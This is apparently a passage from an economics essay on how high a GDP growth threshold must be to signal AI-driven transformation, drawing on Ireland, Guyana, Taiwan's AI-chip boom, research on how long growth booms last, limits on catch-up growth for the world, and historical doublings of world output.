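Other national accounts totals remove some of the distortion. Gross national income (GNI) leaves out profits that belong to foreigners. Net national income also subtracts depreciation, the yearly loss in value of machines, buildings and patents. In the invented example, suppose €5 billion of the extra €6 billion covers depreciation of the patents and €1 billion is profit for the American parent. GNI then rises by €5 billion, and net national income does not rise. The Central Statistics Office figures for 2015 show a similar pattern.

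| Billions of euros, current prices | 2014 | 2015 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 193.2 | 255.8 | 32.4% |
| Gross national income | 164.5 | 203.9 | 24.0% |
| Net national income | 133.6 | 142.3 | 6.5% |

Since 2017 Ireland's Central Statistics Office has published modified gross national income (GNI), which subtracts the depreciation of relocated intellectual property and leased aircraft, as well as the effect of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland (*NIE 2016 FAQS*). Without the second adjustment, profits these companies keep for their mostly foreign shareholders would count as Irish income. The office also publishes modified domestic demand, which is the total of household, government and investment spending, excluding aircraft for leasing and imported intellectual property.

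An official at Ireland's statistics office told reporters in 2016 that "a level shift has occurred," according to the trade journal AJOT. Such shifts can happen more than once. Irish GDP rose by 10.2% in the second quarter of 2026, an annualized rate of 47%, according to the Central Statistics Office (2026).

### Macau's casinos and Taiwan's chips

Macau, a Chinese city of about 700,000 people, earns its income mainly from visitors who gamble. Its output grew by roughly 25% in 2010, as casinos expanded and more mainland Chinese visited. Output fell by more than half in 2020, when the border closed, and rose by about three-quarters in 2023, after visitors returned, but was still below its 2019 level.

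Taiwan is a harder case because it has 23 million people and a wide range of industries. Much of the AI spending described in the previous section also adds to Taiwan's GDP, because chips count towards the GDP of the country that makes them.

Taiwan's output grew by 8.76% in 2025, according to The Standard's *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate in nearly 50* (2026). The statistics office raised its forecast for 2026 from 3.54% in November 2025 to 7.71% in February, as Hung and Kao (2026) report in *Taiwan hikes 2026 economic growth forecast to 7.7% on AI demand*. By August the forecast was 11.05%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026), which also gives first-quarter growth of 15.43%. The November 2026 forecast is 13.28%, above the 12.75% growth of 1987.

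In a statement quoted in ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026), the office attributes the boom to cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure. Goods exports in the first ten months of 2026 were 47.7% higher in dollars than a year earlier, but the office expects real exports of goods and services to grow by only 24% over the full year. Part of the gap comes from shortages that have raised the prices of memory chips and other components. Real GDP excludes these price increases.

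National accounts sort spending into consumption, investment and trade, so they allow only a rough estimate of how much of Taiwan's growth came from AI chips and servers. Growth in the second quarter of 2026 was first estimated at 12.9%, of which net exports (exports minus imports) contributed 5.8 percentage points, according to FXStreet's *Taiwan* (2026). Investment contributed another 4.0 points, which analysts quoted by FocusEconomics (2026) link to the AI infrastructure boom. AI demand accounted for 45% of growth if it was behind all of the net exports and none of the investment, and 76% if it was behind all of both.

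Neither figure is a strict limit. Some exports have nothing to do with AI, and rising share prices and profits at chip companies probably raised consumption. The forecasts point to the upper part of the range. If AI demand explains the whole revision from 3.54% to 13.28%, it accounts for almost three-quarters of growth in 2026. The share could be higher, because the original forecast already assumed some AI demand, or lower, if other things also went better than expected.

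This growth comes from people and factories making hardware for AI. Taiwan's GDP would have grown just as much if the buyers had never used the servers. If customers bought the same amount each year, Taiwan's AI exports would stay high but stop growing. Academia Sinica (2026), Taiwan's national academy, warns that the boom's future depends on continued capital spending, whether the companies find ways to profit from AI, and infrastructure bottlenecks. The statistics office expects growth to halve to 6.51% in 2027.

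A national threshold of 10% would wrongly classify Taiwan in 2026 as transformed by AI. The error would be particularly confusing because AI is causing the growth.

### What could filter these cases out?

These economies together produce less than 2% of the world's output, so their growth could do little to push gross world product over a threshold. A national threshold needs extra conditions to rule out such cases.

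A **minimum population** of 10 million would exclude Guyana, Equatorial Guinea, Macau, Ireland and the Libya of the 1960s. This helps because the same windfall raises growth less in a larger economy. The €63 billion added to Irish GDP in 2015 would have raised American GDP by about 0.4%. But the rule would still include Taiwan and Nigeria. Nigeria had more than 50 million people when its output grew by about 25% in 1970, as its civil war ended and oil production rose.

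This filter would also exclude Singapore, whose boom reflected a real change in how people worked. A small, well-run state with few regulators to persuade could plausibly be the first place where AI runs most firms, and the filter would exclude it too.

One way to test whether growth is spread across sectors is to leave out the fastest-growing industry and check whether the rest of the economy still crosses the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, Guyana passes in every year from 2022 to 2025, because of the spending that oil pays for. A stricter test requires most individual sectors to grow fast. Guyana fails it in the first half of 2026, when services grew by 7.2%, manufacturing grew by 3% and agriculture shrank by 0.5%.

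Taiwan's reliance on AI orders is becoming harder to detect from types of spending alone. In the third quarter of 2026, domestic demand contributed more than 9 percentage points of growth and net exports slightly less than 5, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Darling Taiwan Extends Economic Growth Run Unseen Since 1987* (2026). RTTNews' *Taiwan GDP Growth Revised Higher In Q3* (2026) reports that investment rose 26.7% from a year earlier and consumption 5.5%. Much of that investment is new capacity for AI orders, so a breadth test has to compare industries.

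This filter can exclude real transformations, which may start in only a few industries. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argue that productivity growth in Britain's Industrial Revolution was at first concentrated in a handful of industries, such as cotton and iron. If AI-run industries made up a fifth of an economy and doubled their output in a year, they would add 20 percentage points to growth even if the rest of the economy didn't grow. A strict breadth test would exclude that growth because it came from too few industries.

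Averaging growth over several years smooths out one-time jumps. If Ireland had grown by 4% in each of the four other years, its 26.3% would become a five-year average of 8.1%. Taiwan's growth averages 9.5% over 2025–2027 if the latest forecasts are right, just under a 10% threshold. But averaging doesn't filter out growth from a long series of new oil fields. Guyana has averaged 36.5% over six years, and Equatorial Guinea averaged double-digit growth for more than a decade.

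A long averaging window also delays detection. Suppose AI raises an economy's growth from 2% to 30% a year and keeps it there. The five-year average does not pass 20% until the fourth year of fast growth, when output is already almost three times what it was. If a war or financial crisis ended the boom after three years, the average would never reach 20%, and the test would miss a transformation that had more than doubled output.

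## How long does very fast growth last?

Averaging growth over several years screens out an ordinary boom only if it ends before the averaging period does, as most booms do. Pritchett and Summers found that episodes of per-person growth above 6% a year lasted a median of nine years. Median growth afterwards was 2.1%, about the world average.

### One decade's growth is a poor guide to the next

Their broadest test compares decades rather than growth episodes. For up to 142 countries, they took output per person from the national accounts in Penn World Table 8.0 and fitted a trend to each decade, which limits the influence of an unusual first or last year. They left out countries with less than 25 years of data, including all the Soviet successor states, and also excluded Equatorial Guinea as an outlier.

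A correlation of 1 would mean that growth in one decade perfectly predicted growth in another, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it had no predictive value.

| Decades compared | Correlation of growth rates | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 | 66 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 | 108 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 | 142 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 | 142 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 | 142 |
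| 1950s and 1970s | 0.08 | 66 |
| 1960s and 1980s | 0.28 | 108 |
| 1970s and 1990s | 0.21 | 142 |
| 1980s and 2000s | 0.21 | 142 |
| 1970s and 2000s | −0.02 | 142 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in countries' growth that growth in the earlier decade can account for. This share is under 6% for the 1990s and 2000s, and below 15% for every pair of decades. Using longer periods raises the correlation only a little. It ranges from 0.26 to 0.46 between neighbouring twenty-year periods, and is 0.05 between 1950–1970 and 1990–2010.

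A country's growth rate changes too much from one decade to the next to be explained by its climate and location, which stay the same, or by its culture and institutions, which usually change slowly. Pritchett and Summers suggest that these features affect how rich a country becomes more than how fast it grows in a given decade.

### Regression to the mean, with numbers

When growth in one decade is only weakly related to growth in the next, the growth rates of unusually fast growers will on average fall back towards everyone else's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

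Suppose each country's growth has a permanent part, which reflects lasting advantages, and a temporary part, which reflects things like high export prices or a one-time reform. Average growth is 2% a year and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, roughly as in the historical data. A quarter of the variance between countries comes from the permanent part, so the correlation between countries' growth in different decades is 0.25.

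A country that grew by 8% a year was 6 points above the 2% average. A quarter of that lead, 1.5 points, is likely to be permanent, so the best forecast for the next decade is 3.5% a year. For a country that shrank by 1% a year, the best forecast is growth of 1.25%. The fast-growing country slows even though nothing has gone wrong, because its luck returns to average. If growth follows a normal distribution, about one in a hundred countries that grew by 8% will do so again.

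The equation that Pritchett and Summers estimated from real data gives a similar answer:

growth in the 2000s = 2.3% + 0.205 × growth in the 1990s

A country that grew by 8% in the 1990s would have a forecast of 3.9% for the 2000s. The forecast for any single country could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

Fast growth persists more than slow growth, however. When the two economists estimated the effect separately, leaving out China and India, countries growing faster than average kept 44% of their lead in the next decade, while slower-growing countries kept only 7% of their shortfall. Using the 44% figure raises the forecast for the country growing at 8% to about 4.6%. Growth persisted less in large economies than in small ones.

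### How booms begin and end

Accelerations are fairly common. Hausmann and colleagues found 83 in 106 countries between 1957 and 1992, using the eight-year test described at the start, which requires growth of only 3.5% a year per person. A country had a 2.8% chance of starting an acceleration in any one year, or about 25% over a decade.

Sixty-nine of these countries' accelerations could be followed for roughly another ten years. Growth stayed at 2% or more in 37 cases, fell to between 0 and 2% in 16, and turned negative in 16. Just over half therefore lasted, but only in a weak sense, since 2% is about the long-run average growth rate of rich countries. Accelerations set off by external shocks tended to fade, while those that followed economic reforms were more likely to last. Most reforms, though, produced no acceleration.

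The number of growth accelerations depends heavily on how long the growth has to last. Hausmann and colleagues found 125 with a five-year test but only 37 with a ten-year test. Some of the drop occurs because a longer test leaves fewer possible starting years in the data, and the rest because some bursts of growth ended too soon to pass.

Pritchett and Summers use a higher threshold of 6% and let episodes vary in length. Their procedure allows up to four breaks in a country's history. After the first, a break in the same direction as the previous one must change growth by at least 1 percentage point to count, while a break in the opposite direction must change it by at least 3. The median episode lasts nine years, barely above the eight-year minimum, and the median would be lower if shorter bursts counted.

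Seven of their 28 episodes were still running when the data ended in 2010. The other 21 ended as follows.

| Growth per person in the next episode | Number | Country and year the fast episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 3 | Gabon 1976, Ecuador 1978, Jordan 1982 |
| 0–2% | 7 | Greece 1973, Portugal 1973, Dominican Republic 1976, Malaysia 1979, Paraguay 1980, Thailand 1995, Ireland 2002 |
| 2–3% | 3 | Botswana 1990, Malaysia 1996, Chile 1997 |
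| 3–5% | 6 | Morocco 1968, Japan 1970, Singapore 1980, Cyprus 1984, South Korea 1991, Taiwan 1994 |
| Above 8% | 2 | South Korea 1982, China 1991 |

The median drop was 4.65 percentage points. Lowering the threshold to 4% hardly changes the results. The 70 episodes of growth above 4% also had a median length of nine years, and median growth afterwards was 1.85%.

Slowdowns can also be sudden and very long. After Brazil's boom ended in 1980, its income per person hardly grew for 22 years. Pritchett and Summers think no standard forecasting method would have given that outcome a serious chance in 1980.

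### Do countries slow down at a particular income?

Catch-up growth should slow as the gap with the frontier closes. In *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down*, Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2011) looked for the income at which this happens. They counted a slowdown when growth in GDP per person averaged at least 3.5% a year for seven years and at least 2 percentage points less over the next seven. They included only countries with GDP per person above $10,000, at 2005 international prices.

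Excluding oil exporters, growth slowed on average from 5.6% to 2.1% a year, at a GDP per person of $16,740. Slower productivity growth explains 85% of the drop. Its contribution to growth fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.1, while capital's fell only from 2.4 to 1.8. Diminishing returns to capital were therefore a minor cause. The bigger cause, in their account, was that these countries had run out of underemployed farm workers to move into industry, where imported technology made them more productive.

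The exact income level at which growth slows is much less certain. Using newer data, *Growth Slowdowns Redux* (Eichengreen, Park and Shin, 2013) found two clusters of slowdowns, at $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000. Part of the change comes from South Korea, whose main slowdown moved from 1997, at an income of $17,843, to 1989, at $10,570. The estimate also depends on the income cutoff. In the earlier study, lowering it from $10,000 to $7,500 added 15 cases and reduced the average income at a slowdown to $15,092.

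A country's growth rate predicts a slowdown far better than its income does. Pritchett and Summers estimated that a country with average growth and China's 2011 income had a 4.5% chance of being at or near a slowdown in a given year. That chance would rise to 5.7% if its income were $20,000, and to 14.4% if it had the same income but grew as fast as China.

### Japan and South Korea slowed in steps

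Eichengreen and colleagues date Japan's first slowdown to 1970, when average growth over seven years fell by 6.6 percentage points, and its second to 1992, when it fell by another 3.5. No other country in their sample lost ten points in total. According to Pritchett and Summers, the average Japanese person in 2011 was only 12% richer than twenty years earlier. Total factor productivity doubled between 1961 and 1991, then fell by 6% over the next twenty years.

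South Korea's slowdown was gentler. Growth per person fell from 8.4% a year in the 1980s to 4.4% between 1991 and 2010, still twice the world average, and to around 2% in the early 2020s. The newer data place the main slowdown in 1989, eight years before the 1997 financial crisis.

### China since 2014

China's growth fell from more than 10% in 2010 to less than 8% in 2012. Eichengreen and colleagues report that the IMF was forecasting at the time that growth would rise above 8.2% in 2013 and stay above 8.5% for years afterwards.

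The recovery did not come. By China's official figures, total output grew by 7.8% in 2013, 7.4% in 2014 and 6.0% in 2019. The pandemic reduced growth to 2–3% in 2020 and 2022, with a rebound to more than 8% in 2021. Growth was 5.0% in both 2024 and 2025.

Pritchett and Summers published their warning in 2014, when many forecasters still expected China to grow at about 7% a year for a long time. Their regressions start from China's growth in output per person in 2000–2010, which was 9.7% a year, and account for its low income, which should make it grow faster. The table compares several of their scenarios with China's actual growth, calculated from official output and population figures.

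| Growth per person, 2013–2023 | Per year | Income multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues as in 2000–2010 | 9.7% | 2.5 |
| Growth slows to 7% | 7.0% | 2.0 |
| Regression forecast | 5.0% | 1.6 |
| Growth falls at once to the world average | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| Outcome | about 5.6% | 1.7 |

The regression forecast was the closest, even though the only facts it used about China were its income and past growth. But a conventional IMF forecast did better over the first five years. In October 2013 the IMF expected growth of 6.5% per person a year for 2014–2018, and actual growth was about 6.4%. Knowing a country well seems to help for a few years, but over longer periods the average experience of other countries was the better guide, at least in this case. An OECD forecast that Pritchett and Summers criticized put China's growth at 6.6% per person a year from 2011 to 2030. To reach that average,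 China would have to grow by nearly 9% a year from 2026 to 2030.

China may still grow faster than the 3.9% per person a year that the regressions predict for the twenty years to 2033. After its strong start, it would have to slow to about 1.5% a year from 2026 to match that forecast. But the forecast has a standard error of 1.6 points, and China would need to grow about 5.4% a year until 2033 to end up one standard error above it.

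If China's official statistics overstate growth by one percentage point, actual growth in 2013–2023 was 4.6%, slightly below the forecast. But the forecast started from a rate close to the official one, so the official figures are the fairer comparison.

Pritchett and Summers also warned that growth could stop suddenly instead of slowing gradually. In countries without reliable rule of law, they argued, investors depend on connections to people in power, so a change of power can stop investment abruptly. They found 22 countries that had moved quickly towards democracy after growing faster than average. Growth slowed in 21 of them, by a median of 3 percentage points across all 22. China has had no such transition and no sudden stop. Since Pritchett and Summers considered a sudden stop possible but did not make it their main forecast, its absence so far is only weak evidence against them.

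### Averages, exceptions and hindsight

In East Asia Forum, the economist Paul Hubbard objected that a forecast based on the average country, made in the 1970s just before China turned to markets, would have missed its boom entirely. He also noted that China still had a lot of room to catch up. Its income per person in 1978 was below America's in 1820, and thirty years later it had only reached the American level of the late 1920s. He therefore did not expect China's growth to settle at 2–3% soon, and so far it has not.

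The first objection is true but hard to use in a forecast. Reforms can start a boom that the averages don't predict, and a crisis can end one just as unexpectedly, so a forecaster would have to know which is coming. Hubbard's second point is stronger, because a forecaster can observe how much a country has left to copy. The regressions do include income, but they estimate its effect from countries that mostly failed to take advantage of being behind.

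Some countries did better than the average outcome and kept growing well. Six of the 21 completed episodes were followed by growth of 3–5% a year, and four of those six were in East Asia. After its boom, Singapore grew at 4.2% a year for thirty years. Full regression to 2% is probably too pessimistic for a country that resembles these more than it resembles Gabon or Ecuador.

Dating episodes with hindsight creates a different problem. The statistical procedure puts the breaks where growth changed most, which maximizes the contrast between an episode and what follows. An episode of 6% growth is also almost certain to end in a slowdown, because it could otherwise end only in a further acceleration. Someone in the seventh year of a boom cannot tell how much longer it will last. The comparison of decades avoids this problem because its dates are fixed in advance, and it still shows strong regression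 to the mean.

Whether a boom happened at all can depend on the rule used to identify it. SUERF's *A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations* (2024) points out that Hausmann and colleagues' test detects no acceleration in India since the early 1990s, because growth never rose by 2 percentage points at once and stayed there for eight years. Pritchett and Summers identify two accelerations in the same period, in 1993 and 2002.

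The booms did not end independently either. Ten of the 19 slowdowns came between 1970 and 1982, a period with two world oil crises, and another four came between 1994 and 1997. Some of these booms might have lasted longer if world markets had been calmer. The median of nine years therefore reflects conditions in the late twentieth century more than any general law of growth.

### How long is unusual even for a miracle?

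*Ockham’s Razor and Economic Growth*, by Ovaska and Sumell, gives the longest duration for very fast growth in this literature. They examined GDP per person, adjusted for price differences, in 195 countries from 1800 to 2022, using Gapminder Foundation data. They report that growth above 8% a year lasted at most 50 years and growth of 4–8% lasted at most 70, and that all countries eventually fell back towards 1–2%.

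Fifty years at 8% would make a country 47 times richer. The other studies report nothing close to that. The longest episode above 8% in Pritchett and Summers's list is China's, which began in 1991 and had lasted 19 years when their data ended. China averaged 8.1% over the 44 years from 1978 to 2022, but starting in 1972 to cover a full 50 years would lower the average to about 7.6%.

The definition of a fast period could explain much of the gap. A country that grows by 10.5% a year for thirty years and 5% for the next twenty has averaged 8.3% over fifty years, although its very fast growth ended after thirty. Gapminder also fills in missing early data with rough estimates and interpolation, which can turn a few scattered figures into decades of steady growth, and its wide coverage includes small oil exporters. Fifty years is best treated as an outer limit for a long-run average, not as evidence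 that growth can stay above 8% every year for that long.

The studies do agree that such cases are rare. The table below is based on the 28 episodes. Consecutive episodes above the same rate count as one, so China's two episodes appear as a single 33-year run in the top two rows.

| Growth per person | Runs | Lasted 10 years or more | 15 years or more | 20 years or more | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
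| Above 6% | 26 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Above 7% | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 8% | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 9% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these runs had not ended by 2010, and different dates would change a few numbers. South Korea, for example, averaged 7.0% over the 25 years from 1966, which would add another long run to the second row. The three runs above 9% were in Trinidad and Tobago, Gabon and Angola, all oil or gas exporters.

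Only China, Taiwan, South Korea and Ireland have sustained growth of 6% a year per person for about 15 years or more. At 7%, only China and South Korea have lasted longer than about 12 years, and at 8%, only Japan and China have lasted longer than nine. The fastest growth any economy has sustained for a whole decade is about 9% a year, which Japan managed in the 1960s and, if its official figures are right, China managed in the 2000s.

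## How fast could the whole world grow through catch-up alone?

In 2010, the last year China's economy grew by more than 10%, it produced about a seventh of the world's output, so its growth added only about 1.5 percentage points to the growth of gross world product. Even the largest national booms have been small relative to the world economy, so the world's growth records are much lower than those of individual countries.

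| Period | Growth of gross world product per year | Growth per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.7% | about 5.8% |
| 1964 and 1973, the best years before the pandemic | about 6.5% | about 4.5% |
| Best decade, the ten years to 1973 | 5–5.5% | 3–3.5% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 1950–1998 | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 1820–1950 | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The figure for 2021 comes from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Growth that year is slightly lower in World Bank data, roughly level with 1964 and 1973. Much of the growth in 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic.

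The long-run averages come from Angus Maddison. The OECD, which published them, calls the half century after 1950 the world economy's best ever, with output rising sixfold by 1998. An earlier year of record growth is unlikely but hard to rule out, because the earlier data are sparse. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, notes that only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and he gives no annual figures for Africa before 1950.

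Population growth explains much of the postwar record. World population grew 1.9% a year between 1950 and 1975, the fastest rate in history, according to DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth*. It now grows less than 1% a year, so matching the 4.9% annual output growth of 1950–1973 would require output per person to grow about a percentage point faster than it did then.

Recent growth has been slower. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports IMF estimates of 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027.

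### The best decades of the frontier economy

World growth also depends on the countries that have nobody to catch up with. The United States has been the frontier economy for more than a century. Britain still had higher GDP per person in 1870, but America was well ahead by 1913, according to Broadberry and Fukao in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*. The table shows America's fastest decades outside the world wars and the recovery from the Depression. The first row uses Maddison's estimates, and the others use official American statistics.

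| Ten years | Growth of total output per year | Growth per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | about 5% | about 2.7% |
| 1958–1968 | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 1982–1992 | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.4% | 2.2% |

In the 1870s almost half of the growth came from a rising population, and America was still slightly behind the frontier. That leaves 1958–1968 as the record for a frontier economy in peacetime. Even that decade's growth was somewhat inflated, because 1958 was a recession year and military spending rose with the Vietnam War after 1965. Growth averaged 4.5% between 1959 and 1969.

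No frontier economy has kept up such a pace. IMF (2005) puts long-run growth in output per person in the leading economies at about 1.9% a year. Because population grows slowly in today's rich countries, it is reasonable to assume that their total output grows 2% a year.

### Why the world cannot outgrow its fastest members

Gross world product is a sum, so its growth is a weighted average of national growth rates:

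world growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here *g* is a country's growth rate and *s* is its share of world output at the start of the year. The shares add up to 1, so world growth is a weighted average of national rates and can't exceed the highest of them. If no country grows faster than 10% a year, the world can't either, over any number of years.

The fastest national growth rate in a given year is a loose limit on catch-up growth for the world, because some tiny economy is usually growing very fast. Guyana grew 63.3% in 2022, but the world could not have grown that fast. A useful limit is the fastest rate that large economies have sustained, which is roughly 10% a year, as in Japan in the 1960s and China for three decades.

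The rule can fail for growth per person. Suppose two countries have 100 people each, and everyone earns 10 in one country and 2 in the other. Ten people move from the poor country to the rich one and earn 10 there. Average income hasn't changed in either country, but the world average has risen from 6 to 6.4, or by 6.7%. The world's total output has also risen by 6.7%, but this is less than the 10% rise in the rich country's total output. It is therefore safest to apply the limit to total output.

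A tighter limit comes from splitting the world into followers and frontier economies. Suppose followers produce 60% of world output and all of them grow by 10% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 2%:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

World growth then speeds up, because the faster group becomes a larger part of the total. After ten years, the followers' output has risen from 60 to 155.6 and the others' from 40 to 48.8. The followers now produce 76% of the total, and world output is growing by 8.1% a year. Over the decade, world output has slightly more than doubled, growing by an average of 7.4% a year.

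If the followers kept this up for another ten years, world growth would reach 9%, but by then most of them would have nothing left to copy. Emerging and developing economies have 86% of the population in the IMF's data and about 60% of output, so the average person in a rich country produces about four times as much as one in those economies. If the followers' population grew by 1% a year and that of the rich countries by 0.3%, the gap would close in about twenty years. Growth would average 8% a year over that period and then have to slow.

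### Today's shares, at two sets of prices

The example's 60% share of the world economy for poor countries is close to the real figure, but only at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values every country's output at common international prices, as the Penn World Table does. Their share is smaller at market exchange rates, because a cheap Indian haircut then adds much less to world output than an American one.

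| Economy | Share of world output at PPP, 2025 | Share at market exchange rates, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.6% | 25.7% |
| China | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| India | 8.2% | 3.6% |

The PPP shares come from the country tables in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The market shares are calculated from IMF projections that Kovalenko reproduces in *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*.

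Emerging and developing economies produced 60.6% of world output at PPP in 2025. (The IMF's table gives their total as 60.1%, but the regional shares add up to 60.6%, which also fits the 39.4% for advanced economies.) Their share at market exchange rates was roughly 40%, judging from growth rates. In 2025 advanced economies grew by 1.9%, emerging ones by 4.4% and the world by 2.9% at market weights, which implies a weight of (2.9 − 1.9) ÷ (4.4 − 1.9) for the emerging economies.

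With followers again growing by 10% and the rest by 2%, the two weightings give quite different results.

| Weighting | Followers' share at the start | World growth in year 1 | Followers' share after 10 years | World growth after 10 years | Average over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 60.6% | 6.8% | 77% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Market exchange rates | about 40% | 5.2% | 59% | 6.7% | 5.9% |

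The second row assumes that relative prices stay the same. Prices and exchange rates in fast-growing poor countries usually rise as they get richer, which would increase these countries' weight at market rates and bring the second row somewhat closer to the first.

World growth can be weighted by PPP or by market exchange rates, and both are valid. PPP is closer to the quantity of goods and services people get, while market rates show what a country's output could buy abroad. The IMF uses PPP for its headline growth rate, which makes that rate higher than it would be at market rates. From 2008 to 2017, world growth averaged 3.3% a year at PPP and 2.4% at market rates.

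Dollar output totals cannot replace either rate because they include inflation and exchange-rate movements. World output at market exchange rates rose 14%, from $86.2 trillion in 2020 to $98.4 trillion in 2021, while real growth was 6.5%.

The split between followers and frontier economies is also debatable. The IMF says its classification follows no strict criteria, and many countries in the advanced group are less productive than the United States. If every country except the United States counted as a follower and grew by 10%, the world would grow by 8.8% in the first year at PPP. If the IMF's groups stayed the same but the advanced economies grew at America's record of 4.9%, the world would grow by 8.0%. Both assumptions are far more generous than anything in the historical record, and the results are still below 10%.

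### Could every follower boom at once?

The countries that set growth records mostly did so at different times. Japan's fastest years ended in 1970, South Korea's came in the 1980s, and China's came in the 1990s and 2000s. While one country boomed, most others with room to catch up grew at ordinary rates or stagnated.

Entire regions have grown far more slowly than 10% a year. Over four decades, South Asia averaged just over 5% a year and East Asia and the Pacific averaged 4.9%, according to World Bank data in the World Economic Forum's *Here's how global GDP has changed over the past 40 years*. The East Asia and Pacific figure includes China, but it also includes Japan, a large economy that grew slowly.

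The example is extreme because it assumes that the followers outgrow the leaders by 8 percentage points a year. By Maddison's estimates, reproduced in Macroscan's *A Long View of Global GDP Growth* (2008), developing countries produced 30% of world output in 1950, 36.1% in 1973 and 49% in 1998. To gain share that quickly, they had to outgrow the rest of the world by about 1.2% a year from 1950 to 1973 and 2.1% a year from 1973 to 1998. In 2025 the IMF's emerging economies outgrew the advanced ones by 2.5 percentage points.

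The world came closest to a general catch-up boom between 1950 and 1973, when Western Europe, Japan and much of the developing world grew fast and some countries were still rebuilding. Even then, the world outside the United States grew only about 5.2% a year on Maddison's figures.

Lucas's rule, which links a follower's growth to its distance from the leader, gives a similar result. At a fourfold gap, it predicts annual growth of 4–5% per person, or 5–6% in total with today's population growth. If every follower achieved that, the world would grow by roughly 4–4.5% a year, which would be very good by recent standards but below the 1950–1973 average.

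A boom only in the largest catch-up economies would not be enough either. China and India are forecast to contribute 43.6% of world growth in 2026, according to Voronoi's *Who's Powering Global Economic Growth in 2026?*. If both had grown by 10% in 2025 and every other country had grown at its actual rate, the world economy would have grown by about 4.6%.

Past fast growers also sold much of what they made to richer countries whose economies were growing slowly. This worked because each exporter was small compared with its customers. Suppose rich countries buy goods worth 10% of their output from followers. If those sales grow by 10% a year while the rich economies grow by 2%, the sales will equal 45% of rich countries' output after twenty years. Rich countries' industries, and probably their governments, would resist the imports long before that.

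This obstacle is less absolute than it looks because followers can sell to one another, and in the example they make up most of the world market within ten years under either set of weights. Knowledge also does not run out when more countries use it. But supplies of oil, metals and shipping cannot grow by 10% a year on short notice, so a simultaneous boom would raise their prices much more than China's boom alone did. Each country would also need the stability, investment and competent government that most followers have lacked.

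Global growth has become less widely shared. In October 2026 the IMF reported that 32 countries accounted for 95% of it, compared with 54 in April. Catch-up growth of 7–8% for the whole world is therefore best read as an upper limit. A decade of 4–5% growth would already be unusually good.

### Has world output ever suddenly doubled?

Annual records go back only to 1950, but rough estimates of gross world product reach into prehistory. Researchers can also use those estimates to ask whether world growth has always sped up in stages or has sometimes jumped.

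Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a "slow takeoff" of AI as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. The same should hold at other speeds. For example, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether past growth fits this pattern. It used a data series from Wikipedia, mostly compiled by the economist Brad DeLong. For each date in the series, it measured how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that had taken at most four times as long.

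The study found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled within 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in 6,000 years, probably without an earlier doubling within 24,000. This period includes the beginning of farming.

A third case was nearly an exception. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, then doubled over the next 300 years. It had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the later doubling does not count as an exception.

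These dates depend on estimates that are largely guesses about population. In DeLong's textbook table, world population rises from 5 million in 5000 BC to 50 million in 1000 BC, while output per person rises only from $130 to $160. An error in the assumed number of early farmers could create or remove either exception. AI Impacts warned in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong, and the warning is still on the page.

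The later record is more reliable but contains few doublings. Maddison estimates that world output has grown nearly 300-fold since the year 1000, which is about eight doublings. They all fit the pattern, which is some evidence that growth usually speeds up in stages, but eight is too few to show that a sudden jump is very improbable.

The fastest doubling of world output so far took about 14 years and ended in 1973. Under the pattern, the next record could be as short as a quarter of that, or three and a half years, which means growth of 22% a year. A faster doubling without an intermediate one first would be the first exception since the spread of farming. Growth of 30% a year doubles output in 2.6 years, so to fit the pattern, the world would first have to double its output within about 10.6 years, growing by an average of at least 6.8% a year.

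World output has never doubled within a decade. If every follower country grew by 10% a year, it would double in slightly less than ten years at PPP, but would take about twelve at market exchange rates.

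## How far above the records must an AI growth threshold sit?

No ordinary cause has ever made the world economy grow by 10% in a year, but a new oil industry made Guyana's economy grow by 63%. The threshold needed therefore depends on which economy it applies to and how many years the growth must last.

The table below tests thresholds of 10, 15, 20 and 30% a year against the historical record. A country counts as a false positive if its total output grew at the threshold rate or faster over the whole period, starting from its highest level to date. This excludes rebounds. The United States represents the frontier. The cells give clear examples rather than a full list.

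| Economy | Threshold | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any country | 10% | Japan, Singapore and China in their booms; Taiwan 2026 (forecast) | Japan, Singapore, China; United States 1939–1944 | Japan, Singapore, China |
| Any country | 15% | United States 1941–1943; Ireland 2015; Guyana 2020–2025 | Guyana 2019–2024; Libya in the 1960s | Libya in the 1960s |
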